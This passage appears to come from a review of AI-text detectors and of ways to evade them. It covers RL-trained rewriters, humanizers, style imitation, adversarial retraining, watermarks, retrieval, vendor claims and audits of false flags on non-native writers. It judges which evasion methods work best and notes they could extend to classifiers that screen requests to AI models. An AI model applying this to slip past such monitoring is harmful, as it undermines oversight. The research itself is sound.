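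The meaning scores look too high. The tenth version of the police story changes the date of an earlier scandal from 2016 to November 2018 and quotes the force as "appalled", a quotation that is not in the original. It still scored 9. In the summary of the novel, a young woman became a little girl and two communities in Jerusalem became two countries. A teacher who knew the subject might well notice such errors, and they would hardly be acceptable in a scientific paper.

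The same study tested other methods against GPTZero and Pangram. StealthRL, which had pushed four open detectors down to 2.4%, made no useful progress against either, and plain paraphrasing also failed. DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model, had some success but lost more meaning for the same gain.

The tool also worked when the researchers started from assistant versions of Llama and Qwen, provided they gave them the same training. Model size made little difference above about 4 billion parameters. But the method failed on GPT-4.1-nano, which the researchers could train only through OpenAI's own service. Its rewrites preserved the original text's meaning, but both detectors still rated them as AI. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's process preserves the assistant's writing patterns, though they couldn't check this. If they are right, an evader needs a model whose weights can be downloaded.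 Many such models are available, so this requirement is only a small obstacle.

### What evasion does to the writing

Some models evade detectors by writing worse. *Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes an entry to a competition at the ELOQUENT lab in September 2026, where teams generate text meant to pass detectors they have never seen. Tommasel and Rodriguez built a stand-in detector modelled on one of the best systems from the previous year and trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama against it.

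Before training, one of the model's 66 texts passed the stand-in detector. After training, 65 passed when the model could make up to ten attempts at each and keep the best, and 39 passed with a single attempt. The average text shrank from 551 words to 374, with a smaller vocabulary, easier sentences and more repeated phrases. Without a drift penalty, the model repeated the same tokens. Against the competition's detectors, the team's two submissions came sixth and seventh. Like StealthRL, the model had learned to evade one kind of detector, and this ability only partly transferred to others.

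StealthRL's losses were more serious. Ranganath and Ramesh used a separate model to estimate whether each rewrite and its original implied one another. The average score was 0.97 for plain paraphrases and 0.32 for StealthRL's rewrites. An AI judge rated the writing quality of StealthRL's rewrites at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for plain paraphrases. This loss of quality may not be inevitable. In a smaller trial that the researchers used to choose their settings, training with the same reward produced rewrites with a quality score of 4.1, and three of the detectors caught an average of 5% of them.

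The choice of measure makes a large difference. Many of these studies use embedding similarity, in which a model turns each text into a list of numbers and a formula compares the lists. StealthRL's rewrites scored 0.90 out of 1 on this measure, compared with the 0.32 given earlier. Embedding similarity can stay high even when the meaning changes. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two groups in the sentence "The vaccine was effective in adults but ineffective in children", it fell by about half a percent. David and Gervais report median similarities above 0.94 for *AuthorMist*, but this does little to show that the facts survived, and they noticed occasional changes of meaning themselves, especially in technical text.

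DEPO treats preserving meaning as a constraint rather than a goal to be traded against evasion. During training, the weight on meaning rises whenever the rewrites' average similarity to the originals falls below a set level, and falls again once they comply. DEPO measures similarity with BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word in context. With the minimum set at 0.85, the MAGE classifier's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 92% for unaltered text to 4% for DEPO's rewrites. The classifier detected 72% of plain paraphrases, which were about as similar to their originals, so evading it didn't require changing the wording more than an ordinary paraphrase does.

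Raising the limit from 0.85 to 0.90 ended the evasion almost completely, cutting the average probability the classifier gave that a rewrite was human-written from 71% to 2%. This shows that an evader needs freedom to change the wording, and someone rewriting a legal clause or a mathematical proof has less of it than someone rewriting a story. It doesn't show that evasion requires changing the meaning, because BERTScore penalizes new wording as well as new meaning. The plain paraphrases, at 0.854, would have missed the stricter limit too. A rewrite can also meet that limit and still contain a serious error, since the reversed vaccine sentence scores 0.93.

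### How the studies compare

| Study | Use of a detector | Results on other detectors | Meaning and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicks and colleagues | Scores during training | Good on some open detectors; of the commercial ones, mainly Originality | Little loss with a firm drift penalty, nonsense with a weak one |
| David and Gervais | Scores during training, and again to pick the best of eight rewrites | From no success to complete success, depending on the pair | High embedding similarity, with some changes of meaning |
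| Cheng and colleagues | A score for every candidate word | Large drops on most of eight open detectors | AI judge: about 4.5 out of 5, against 4.75 for plain paraphrase |
| Ranganath and Ramesh | Scores from two open detectors during training | 0.2% and 8.9% caught by two others; failed against RADAR, GPTZero and Pangram | Heavy loss of meaning |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores from one open detector during training | Usually weaker than on the training detector | As similar in wording as a plain paraphrase |
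| Xu and colleagues | None | Worked on GPTZero and Pangram | Meaning falls as rounds are added |
| Tommasel and Rodriguez | A stand-in during training, and again to choose among attempts | Sixth and seventh place | Shorter, simpler, more repetitive |

Training a generator against an old open detector is a poor way to evade a university's commercial detector. The evidence favours two other methods. The first is to train on scores from the commercial detector itself or from another strong detector, which worked against Originality in two separate studies. The second is to rewrite the text with a lightly trained open model. A vendor can slow the first method by limiting queries or hiding scores, but these measures don't affect the second, which never uses a detector.

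The loss of quality is harder to judge, since most of these figures come from similarity formulas or AI judges. A student's grade comes from a teacher, who may overlook stiff prose but mark down an invented date. The studies also rewrote mostly passages of a few hundred words, and errors would have more chances to accumulate in a long essay.

In principle, the same training would work against detectors that don't judge authorship, such as a classifier that screens requests to an AI model, if the classifier returned scores and allowed enough attempts. The finding about base models doesn't carry over, because it concerns the traces that assistant training leaves in prose. Loss of meaning would matter more, because a disguised request is useless if the model answers a different question.

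## Experiments in which the detector is improved in response

The generators in the last section were trained against detectors that did not change. In practice, a developer can collect texts that evaded the detector, label them as AI-written and retrain the classifier, a method called adversarial training. This method can be used with any detector that learns from examples, including one that screens requests to an AI model. Binoculars is not trained on labeled examples, so its developers could only change its reference models or its threshold.

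A retrained classifier learns whatever separates the new examples from human writing, which may be specific to the tool that produced them. Some humanizers swap in synonyms without regard to context, producing "bosom peril" for "breast cancer" and, in one student essay, "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." (Pangram, 2025). Others delete the spaces between sentences or replace ordinary spaces with a rare "thin space" character. Training on enough of these texts will let a classifier catch more of them, but it won't help against a tool that fluently rewrites whole sentences. To catch text from unfamiliar tools, the detector has to learn features that rewriting doesn't change.

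### Training both sides together

In *RADAR*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023) trained a rewriter and a detector against each other to improve the detector. They took 160,000 passages of human web text and had a language model continue the opening of each to create a matching set of AI passages. The rewriter reworded the AI passages, and its reward was the detector's estimate of the probability that the result was human-written. The detector then trained on the human passages, the AI passages and the rewrites. These two steps alternated until the detector stopped improving.

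The researchers then tested RADAR on rewrites by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they had not used in training. RADAR's AUROC was about 32% higher than that of the best of six existing detectors.

This advantage didn't carry over to later models. RADAR had been trained on text from the models and the rewriter of 2023. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested it on text from four recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *GPTZero*, a technical report from the detector company of that name. At a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 3.3% of the AI essays and none of the AI texts in four other genres. GPTZero had reason to make a competing detector look bad, but RADAR is free to download, so anyone can repeat the test.

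### DAMAGE and the humanizer market

*DAMAGE* (2025), by Masrour, Emi and Spero of Pangram, gives the fullest public account of retraining a detector. They first examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, whose makers sell mainly to students, but also to marketers who want search engines to rank their AI-written blog posts. Two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store of custom chatbots were humanizers. Some humanizers were ordinary language models instructed to write more like a person.

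The researchers sorted the tools by the quality of their output. Eight preserved the tone and complexity of the original, four made the writing worse but kept its message, and seven often produced nonsense, such as invented citations or rows of question marks. They also had GPT-4o compare each original with its humanized version and choose the more fluent one. It chose the humanized version 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst.

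They then trained two versions of a classifier, a baseline without humanized text and one that also trained on passages humanized by the eight best tools. The researchers put human essays through the same tools and labeled the results as human, so that the classifier would not flag text as AI-written just because a tool had altered it. They tested both versions on student essays, many by non-native speakers of English, and on AI essays with the same topics and lengths.

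| Detector | AI text caught | Humanized AI text caught | Human text flagged | Humanized AI text caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 28.2% |
| RADAR | 70.7% | 79.3% | 51.9% | 5.1% |
| Pangram's baseline | 100% | 73.1% | 0.27% | 95.7% |
| Pangram's retrained classifier | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |

The first three columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. At those thresholds, retraining raised detection of humanized text from 73.1% to 97.5%, but it also increased false positives more than twelvefold. Suppose that all 1,000 AI essays in the earlier example of 10,000 essays were humanized. The baseline would flag 731 of them and 24 human essays, so about 3% of the flagged essays would be human-written. The retrained classifier would flag 975 AI essays and 306 human ones, raising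 that share to 24%.

The last column shows that most of the apparent gain came from the retrained detector being more likely to label any text AI-written. With false positives held at 5%, retraining raised detection only from 95.7% to 98.3%. That still cut misses by more than half, but a 5% false positive rate is far higher than a school should accept, and the paper gives no comparison at 1%.

Pangram's more cautious commercial version caught 93.7% of humanized text, according to *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers* (Masrour, 2025), which gave no false positive rate. The company later said that several of its internal models catch nearly all humanized text, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI.

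*DAMAGE* doesn't report separate results for humanizing tools that were absent from the classifier's training data. The best evidence on how a detector handles unfamiliar tools comes from the baseline, which was trained without any humanized text and still caught 73.1% of it with very few false positives. Some of what a detector learns from ordinary AI text therefore still works on rewritten text.

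Finally, the researchers attacked their own detector. They collected humanized texts that it had failed to flag, paired each with the AI text it came from, and used OpenAI's training service to train GPT-4o to turn the AI versions into the humanized ones. The resulting humanizer rewrote 2,000 AI essays, and the retrained classifier still caught 93.2% of the rewrites at its default threshold. The rewrites were about as fluent as those of the middle group of tools.

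This attack was fairly mild. It used one round of training, no detector scores, and a model that outsiders can train only through OpenAI. Masrour and colleagues suspect that a humanizer's underlying model leaves traces that such training can't erase. That may be true of GPT-4o, but Xu and colleagues later evaded Pangram's and GPTZero's detectors with lightly trained open models.

### What the vendors measured and what they advertise

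In August 2025, Pangram reported catching 90% to 100% of the output from each of 20 humanizers, and said that most of what it missed was garbled enough for a reader to notice. Jabarian and Imas, who are independent of Pangram, also found that it held up well against the humanizer StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more of StealthGPT's output. But StealthGPT was one of the eight tools in the group Pangram had used for retraining, so their test did not use a humanizer that was new to Pangram.

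GPTZero's 2026 report describes a broader program of retraining. The detector's developers asked models to disguise their own text, in some cases by translating it through up to four languages. They also used paraphrasing models such as DIPPER and bought output from commercial humanizers. In the most demanding attack, they used the detector's internal calculations to find and replace the words that most affected its classification.

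The report then compares three products on 1,000 AI texts altered by nine commercial humanizers and other methods. GPTZero caught 93.5%, Originality 57.3% and Pangram 3.1 49.7%. However, GPTZero picked the tools, and the report refers to the same list of services for both its training data and its test. The 93.5% therefore shows how well retraining works against known tools. Thomas, in *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, a post on GPTZero's website, gives the same figure and advertises the product with three hand-picked examples that GPTZero caught and Pangram missed.

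Two weeks after GPTZero's report, Pangram released version 3.2. Thai (2026), in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*, wrote that the new version improved the detection rate for humanized text "by 4x" on an internal test, but did not give the rate. Taken literally, this means version 3.1 caught at most a quarter of those texts, far below the 90% or more that Pangram had reported six months earlier. Thai may have meant that version 3.2 missed a quarter as many texts as version 3.1 did.

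A rival's test suggests a smaller improvement. In Adam and Cui's *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Pangram 3.2 caught 68.1% of humanized texts with a false positive rate of 0.11%, and a newer GPTZero caught 91.8% with a false positive rate of 0.21%. The test covered more than 12 humanizers instead of nine, so it isn't an exact rerun.

Pangram claimed that version 3.3, released in May 2026, catches twice as many humanized texts as before, but again gave no absolute figure. The product's technical summary, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), gives false positive rates for twelve kinds of human writing, from zero for speeches to 0.49% for poetry, but no detection rate for humanized text. Most of the false positive rates come from thousands of texts, so chance is unlikely to have distorted them much.

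The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports the company's claim that Pangram 4, which followed in July, catches 98.8% of text from 13 common humanizers and flags only 0.0041% of human writing. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same false positive rate, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916. At least one of these three figures must come from a different test or a different score, because a detector that misses 0.34% of AI texts at that false positive rate would have an AUROC of at least 0.9965.

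A high average across 13 chosen tools also guarantees little about any other tool. For example, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten abstracts after the abstracts were humanized.

### How long an advantage lasts

Neither side seems to have kept an advantage for much more than half a year. Pangram had strong results in August 2025, but in February 2026 GPTZero measured its success rate at 49.7%. Part of the difference may come from GPTZero's choice of texts, but Thai also wrote that more kinds of humanizers had come on the market in recent months. By July 2026, Pangram was again reporting almost complete success.

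Text from new language models can also evade detectors when no one is trying to evade them. When it released version 3.3, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in the preceding weeks. Vendors respond with frequent updates. GPTZero, for example, released 15 versions in 2025.

Vendors can also make their detectors harder to study, for example by charging more for queries. The Decoder reports that Pangram 4 costs five cents per 100 words. At that price, checking 10,000 passages of 300 words would cost $1,500, at least ten times the usual price when Nicks and colleagues ran their attacks. That might deter a student, but a company that sells humanizers can easily afford it.

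Refusing access altogether is a stronger measure, but it also keeps out people who want to check the vendor's claims. Adam and Cui write that Turnitin gives access only to educators and that Copyleaks blocked GPTZero's account. They accept that vendors have reason to fear humanizers, but argue that nobody can verify a detector they aren't allowed to test.

Hiding a detector's scores offers limited protection. Pangram's attack on its own detector required only information about which texts had passed. GPTZero shows users much more. Its Deep Scan feature identifies the sentences that contributed most to a verdict of AI authorship, and removing those sentences lowered the score in GPTZero's own test. The feature can help honest writers understand why their text was flagged, but evaders can also use it to choose which sentences to rewrite.

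Updating a detector without notice can defeat even an evader who never queries it, because a rewriting method that worked last week may fail today. It also makes verdicts less stable for everyone else. When the research group Epoch AI tested several detectors, it had to specify that it used the versions available in June 2026. Pangram released a bug fix five days after version 3.3 that changed up to 3% of its predictions, so an author who had checked a manuscript before the fix could not rely on getting the same result after it.

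### Judging the ideas

Since humanizers mostly change wording, a detector might work better if it ignored wording. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) reduced a million web documents to outlines of their main points, paraphrased the outlines to remove the original phrasing, and trained a classifier on them. On texts written entirely by people or entirely by AI, the classifier detected 91.1% of the AI texts with 0.6% false positives, not far behind Pangram 4's 97.3% and 0.3%.

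The researchers also had people write 50 stories from AI-generated outlines. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them and Pangram flagged 8%. When AI had instead reworded or polished human writing, IdeaLens left about 95% of the texts unflagged. IdeaLens would therefore be of little use to a school that forbids AI wording, though a school that cares mainly about who did the thinking might prefer it.

IdeaLens is a trained classifier, so an evader could in principle optimize against it too. It tends to score ideas as more human when they are backed by named, checkable sources, and an evader could ask a model to add such sources.

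### Searching the provider's past outputs

*Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed that companies keep a copy of everything their models generate. When a school submits an essay, the system finds the stored output closest to it in meaning or vocabulary and flags the essay if the match is close enough. This method doesn't require knowing how AI writing differs from human writing. With 15 million stored outputs, it caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate.

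Rewriting hurts this method much less because a useful rewrite has to keep most of the original's content. Embedding similarity is insensitive to factual errors, which helps here because the search can still find the source of a rewrite that introduces them. To avoid detection, a user would have to change the substance of the essay or assemble it from many separate outputs.

A larger store of chatbot outputs gives a human-written essay more chances to resemble one of them, so the similarity threshold has to rise as the store grows. A student who asks a chatbot to correct the commas in their own essay also leaves a nearly identical copy in the store. The provider would have to compare each output with the user's request to see who wrote the text first.

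Only the provider can build the store of outputs, which requires it to retain users' private conversations and let outsiders search them, at least indirectly. A school would also need every major provider to take part, since a search of one company's outputs would not find text generated by another's model.

### Watermarks

A watermark puts evidence of machine authorship into the text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model picks each word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words.

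Suppose half of the vocabulary is green each time. A person who doesn't know the key will use about *n*/2 green words in a text of *n* words. If the text contains *G* green words, the detector calculates how many standard deviations this is above the expected number:

*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / (√*n* / 2)

If 130 of 200 words are green, *z* is 4.2. A score that high would occur by chance in about one human text in 90,000. This rate doesn't depend much on how the person writes, because plain or formulaic prose is no more likely than other prose to match a secret random list. A watermark should therefore avoid much of the bias other detectors have against some groups of writers.

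Rewriting removes the evidence because a word's color depends on the word before it. If a paraphrase leaves only a third of the word pairs intact, the expected share of green words falls from 65% to 55%, or 110 out of 200, and *z* drops to 1.4. A detector with a 1% false positive rate requires a *z* of about 2.3, so it would catch fewer than one in five of these texts. The text would have to be nine times as long to restore the original strength of evidence.

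The watermark in Google's SynthID works on a similar principle and did even worse. Masrour and colleagues watermarked 1,000 texts of about 200 tokens each from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. At a 1% false positive rate, the watermark detector caught 66.5% of the unaltered texts. After DIPPER paraphrased them, it caught 1.5%, barely more than the 1% it would have caught by flagging texts at random. It would probably have caught more if the texts had been longer.

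Only the provider can add the watermark, just as only the provider can keep a store of outputs. It also has to decide who may check for the watermark. If anyone can check, an evader can keep rewriting the text until the watermark is gone. If only a few institutions can check, outsiders can't verify an accusation. A provider that adds a watermark also risks losing customers who don't want one.

Even if every AI company cooperated, neither method would cover models that people download and run themselves. Nobody keeps a central record of what these models write, and users control the program that picks each word, so they can leave out the watermark. A student can also use a downloaded model to rewrite watermarked text from a commercial one. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites two openly published humanizer models, one with 12 billion parameters. Gemma-2B-IT is also free to download, and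 Masrour and colleagues ran it without the watermark to produce the 1,000 unmarked texts for their comparison.

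## Independent audits of commercial text detectors

Vendors choose the texts, humanizers and competing detectors in their own tests. Since 2025, economists, journalists and several university groups have tested commercial detectors independently. Their audits mostly confirm that the best products make few errors on human prose from before ChatGPT and on undisguised AI text. Detection gets worse when a model imitates a particular writer. Detectors also flag many drafts that a person wrote and a model polished.

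### Setting the false positive rate first

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, gathered 1,992 human passages from before 2020. Half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same subject and at about the same length. Jabarian and Imas ran the human and AI passages through the 2025 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality, and through RoBERTa-base, a free detector built to identify GPT-2 text.

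With every detector's threshold set at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human-written passages, while Originality flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa-base 95%. Pangram and GPTZero each missed less than 3% of any model's text. Originality missed between 3% and 37%, depending on the model.

Because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on different products, Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors at fixed policy caps. The table gives the share of AI passages that each detector missed once its threshold met the cap, as a range across the four models:

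| Cap on false positives | Pangram missed | Originality missed | GPTZero missed | RoBERTa-base missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

Only Pangram caught nearly all the AI text while meeting the 0.5% cap on false flags. GPTZero caught at least 97% of the AI text under a 1% cap but none under the 0.5% cap. It gave 14 human passages scores as high as those it gave to AI text, so any threshold that cleared them would clear the AI text too. The 1% cap allows 19 false flags, enough to cover all 14, but the 0.5% cap allows only nine. GPTZero therefore missed the stricter cap by five passages, and another sample of the same size might by chance have contained fewer of them.

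Jabarian and Imas also tried capping the false positive rate at 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test that cap. One false flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram made one under the 0.01% cap. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same human passages they used to measure the errors, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is.

Very short texts were harder to classify. On human reviews of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was about 2% and GPTZero's about 3%, so neither would have met a 1% cap. Originality rejected many of these texts as too short to judge. Pangram missed 22% of the very short news items by Claude Opus 4, although that seems to mean two out of nine. At least one of the short "AI passages" is a refusal, in which Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a joke about people with dwarfism, so flagging it correctly is little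 evidence of a detector's accuracy.

The economists tested one humanizer, StealthGPT, which Pangram had already trained against. Originality did better than GPTZero, missing between 2% and 21% of the text that StealthGPT had rewritten.

### Imitation and deliberate attacks

Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on harder material. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. For the AI texts, it showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by one of these authors and asked for a new piece in the same style. The same model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a prompt of a few words, with no author to imitate.

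| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero (May 2026 model) | Originality Turbo 3.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI texts missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Imitations of scientists missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Originality flagged about one in ten human stories as AI-written, and these made up 16 of its 19 false flags. In the 2025 audit, it flagged almost no human text, even though half of that text came from novels, but it missed up to 37% of a model's output. Perhaps the newer release catches more AI text but also falsely flags more human text. The choice of fiction may also matter, since the novels in the 2025 audit were from before 2000.

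The imitation required no training, no humanizer and no access to a detector. It worked best on scientific writing, where 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations evaded Pangram. Instructions to copy a person's style may suppress some of the assistant habits that base models never acquire. This would fit the finding that detectors classify base-model text as human. Any student with five old essays could try the same method, but it might work less well for them, because the models' training data may have included these well-known authors' work and will not have included an ordinary student's.

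Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a passage "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting it as a detection lowers the miss rate on imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero. Neither product labeled any of the 495 human passages "Mixed".

Also in June 2026, the online publication Indicator tested Pangram for weaknesses. Its tester noticed that AI text tended to pass if it rhymed or repeated itself, built 588 samples to exploit this, and got 86% of them past the detector. Slightly changing the word order of a short passage could also reverse Pangram's classification. The tester was still "relatively impressed" with how well Pangram resisted attack.

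The two judgements are compatible. The 86% measures how reliably a known weakness works, but that weakness depends on rhyme, which isn't an option in a chemistry report. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary evader would succeed. It does show that one person with a few days and free access to verdicts can find a kind of text that a leading detector handles badly, and the next weakness found may work in an essay. Indicator concludes that a detector's verdict should be one part of a wider investigation.

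### Which writers detectors wrongly flag

Much of the concern about bias goes back to an early test in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency exam, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

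The researchers blamed predictable wording. The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, as expected from people writing with a limited vocabulary. To check this explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, and the average flag rate fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose to 57%. So the detectors were much more likely to flag the original TOEFL essays than the versions an AI had edited.

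The test was small, and its two groups differed in age and task as well as language. Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2. Current products work differently (Pangram doesn't use perplexity, according to Epoch AI), so the 61% is a poor guide to how they behave.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Each application included at least five essays, usually of 250 to 500 words. The first three of the six yearly cycles had deadlines before ChatGPT's release or, for the third, one day after it, so almost any flag in those cycles is an error. GPTZero 3.9 wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants in those cycles, and Pangram 3.1 did so for 0.3%. The error rate per essay was between 0.1% and 0.3% for GPTZero and no more than 0.1% for Pangram.

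Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or people who had to submit an English test score. This is reassuring, and their data is much closer to what a university would see than 91 essays from an internet forum. But the false positive rates amount to roughly 30 wrongly flagged applicants for GPTZero and 10 for Pangram, too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups. Applicants to a competitive American program also probably write better English than many first-year students from abroad.

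The share of applicants with at least one false flag was close to five times the share of essays falsely flagged. It would have been lower if most of the false flags had fallen on the same few people, so few applicants seem to have had a machine-like style that a detector would repeatedly flag. Students submit many more than five pieces of work over a degree, so their chance of being falsely flagged at least once will also be much higher than the rate for a single piece.

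The researchers removed page headers, formatting marks and the text of the essay questions before running the detectors. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to something else. Some of the 865 may have been AI-written, but a university that doesn't clean its files may still see more false flags than these rates suggest.

Pangram, a detector vendor, reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on English by second-language writers, compared with 0.01% in general, and considers the difference insignificant. It also compared itself with Turnitin on texts of at least 300 words from Turnitin's own evaluation, and reports that Turnitin flagged 1.4% of second-language texts and 1.3% of native ones. If this competitor's figures are right, Turnitin's false positive rate is nearly the same for both groups but above 1% in each.

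In a less favourable recent study, *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested GPTZero and two other online tools on 72 journal abstracts and reported that errors fell disproportionately on non-native authors and certain disciplines. But each language group had only 36 abstracts, so a single flag changes a group's rate by almost three percentage points.

Free detectors can wrongly flag far more human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers from an English editing service where one of the researchers works. They ran 13 open detectors on the documents written before ChatGPT's release. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and RADAR flagged 88%. A simple word-probability method flagged 100%, mainly because its default threshold is useless. The study had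 no native writers for comparison, so these rates don't measure bias against non-native writers.

The documents do show the effect of editing, because the service kept versions of each one from before and after a human editor worked on it. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered the MAGE classifier's from 17% to 8%. Paying for professional editing may therefore raise or lower a writer's risk of being falsely flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses.

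There is less evidence on other groups, and most of it concerns detectors that schools no longer have reason to use. *BAID* (2025) compared four open detectors on about 200,000 texts grouped by dialect, age, school grade and other traits. It found uneven performance across groups, mainly because the detectors missed a lot of AI text. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, but a gap of 1.7% to 1.2% remained after they cut every post to 300 words. Forum membership is only a rough sign of who is autistic, and nobody knows whether current products show the same gap.

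Versions of that same OpenAI detector flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages and 93% of Park and colleagues' manuscripts. Casual posts differ from formal prose, but differences this large suggest that the teams also set up the detector differently. A false positive rate from one study can be almost useless to another user of nominally the same tool.

### Human drafts that AI has edited

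Many people write a draft themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve the English. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on this kind of writing, using research letters from a dermatology journal. GPTZero rated 97% to 100% of the published letters as human. After ChatGPT polished them for "readability and flow", GPTZero flagged 75% to 85% as AI-generated, 15% to 25% of them with high confidence. Originality gave similar results.

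Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) point out in *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* that the authors' first language made no difference to these rates after polishing. They were replying to Du and Koga (2025), who had objected in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* that working at an American institution doesn't make someone a native speaker. The objection is fair, since many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. But even if a detector treats all polished texts alike, it will flag a group more often if that group relies more on AI polishing.

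*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports a larger experiment with journal abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each: the abstract refined on its own, the abstract refined with the full article for context, and a new abstract written from the article alone.

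| Abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Refined by AI from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
| Refined by AI with the article for context | 80% | 45% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |

The study concludes that honest authors who use AI to polish their prose run a higher risk of punishment than cheats who use a humanizer, since fewer than 4% of the AI versions remained flagged after humanizing. The flag rates support this, but the "refining" went well beyond correcting punctuation, because the prompts asked for better prose that sounded more human and required at least some changes. Pangram's 64% and 80% are therefore detection rates for an institution that forbids AI wording, but intolerable false positive rates for one that allows rewriting. The experiment doesn't show how often detectors would flag authors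 who use AI only to correct grammar.

Recent writing makes poor test material because its authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts published from 2023 to 2025 before any refining, including 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Many of the recent theologians may have used AI, which would explain the high rate without bias against them, because Pangram had flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts. Nobody can check whether they did, because journals rarely know how an author produced an abstract.

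A separate label for mixed texts could let a school treat polished drafts leniently, but in the admissions essays that label was much less reliable than a plain verdict of AI. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" verdicts at any level of confidence, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants falsely flagged rose to between 5% and 7% a year for GPTZero and between 6% and 12% for Pangram. The newer versions that Epoch AI tested made no such error on its 495 passages, so the label may have improved, although published writers wrote those passages.

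Hao (2026), of ETS, the company behind the Graduate Record Examination, writes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that no generally applicable method can yet reliably identify texts of mixed origin. Hao describes an exception for exams that reuse a small number of questions. The examiner has a model write about 200 essays on each question, then looks for long stretches that a candidate's essay shares with any of them. This can catch a candidate who memorized or lightly edited an AI answer, but it wouldn't help a teacher who sets a new question each term.

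### What a clean result can show

If a detector flags innocent texts at a true rate *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, a detector would make no errors on 495 texts less than once in a hundred tries. At 0.6%, it would do so about one time in twenty. Finding no errors on 495 texts therefore rules out only rates above 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is approximately 3/*n*.

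Several smaller tests also found no false positives, including *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, and a study of 160 genuine student assignments mentioned by HEPI. The largest test, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period before machine text was common, and Pangram flagged two.

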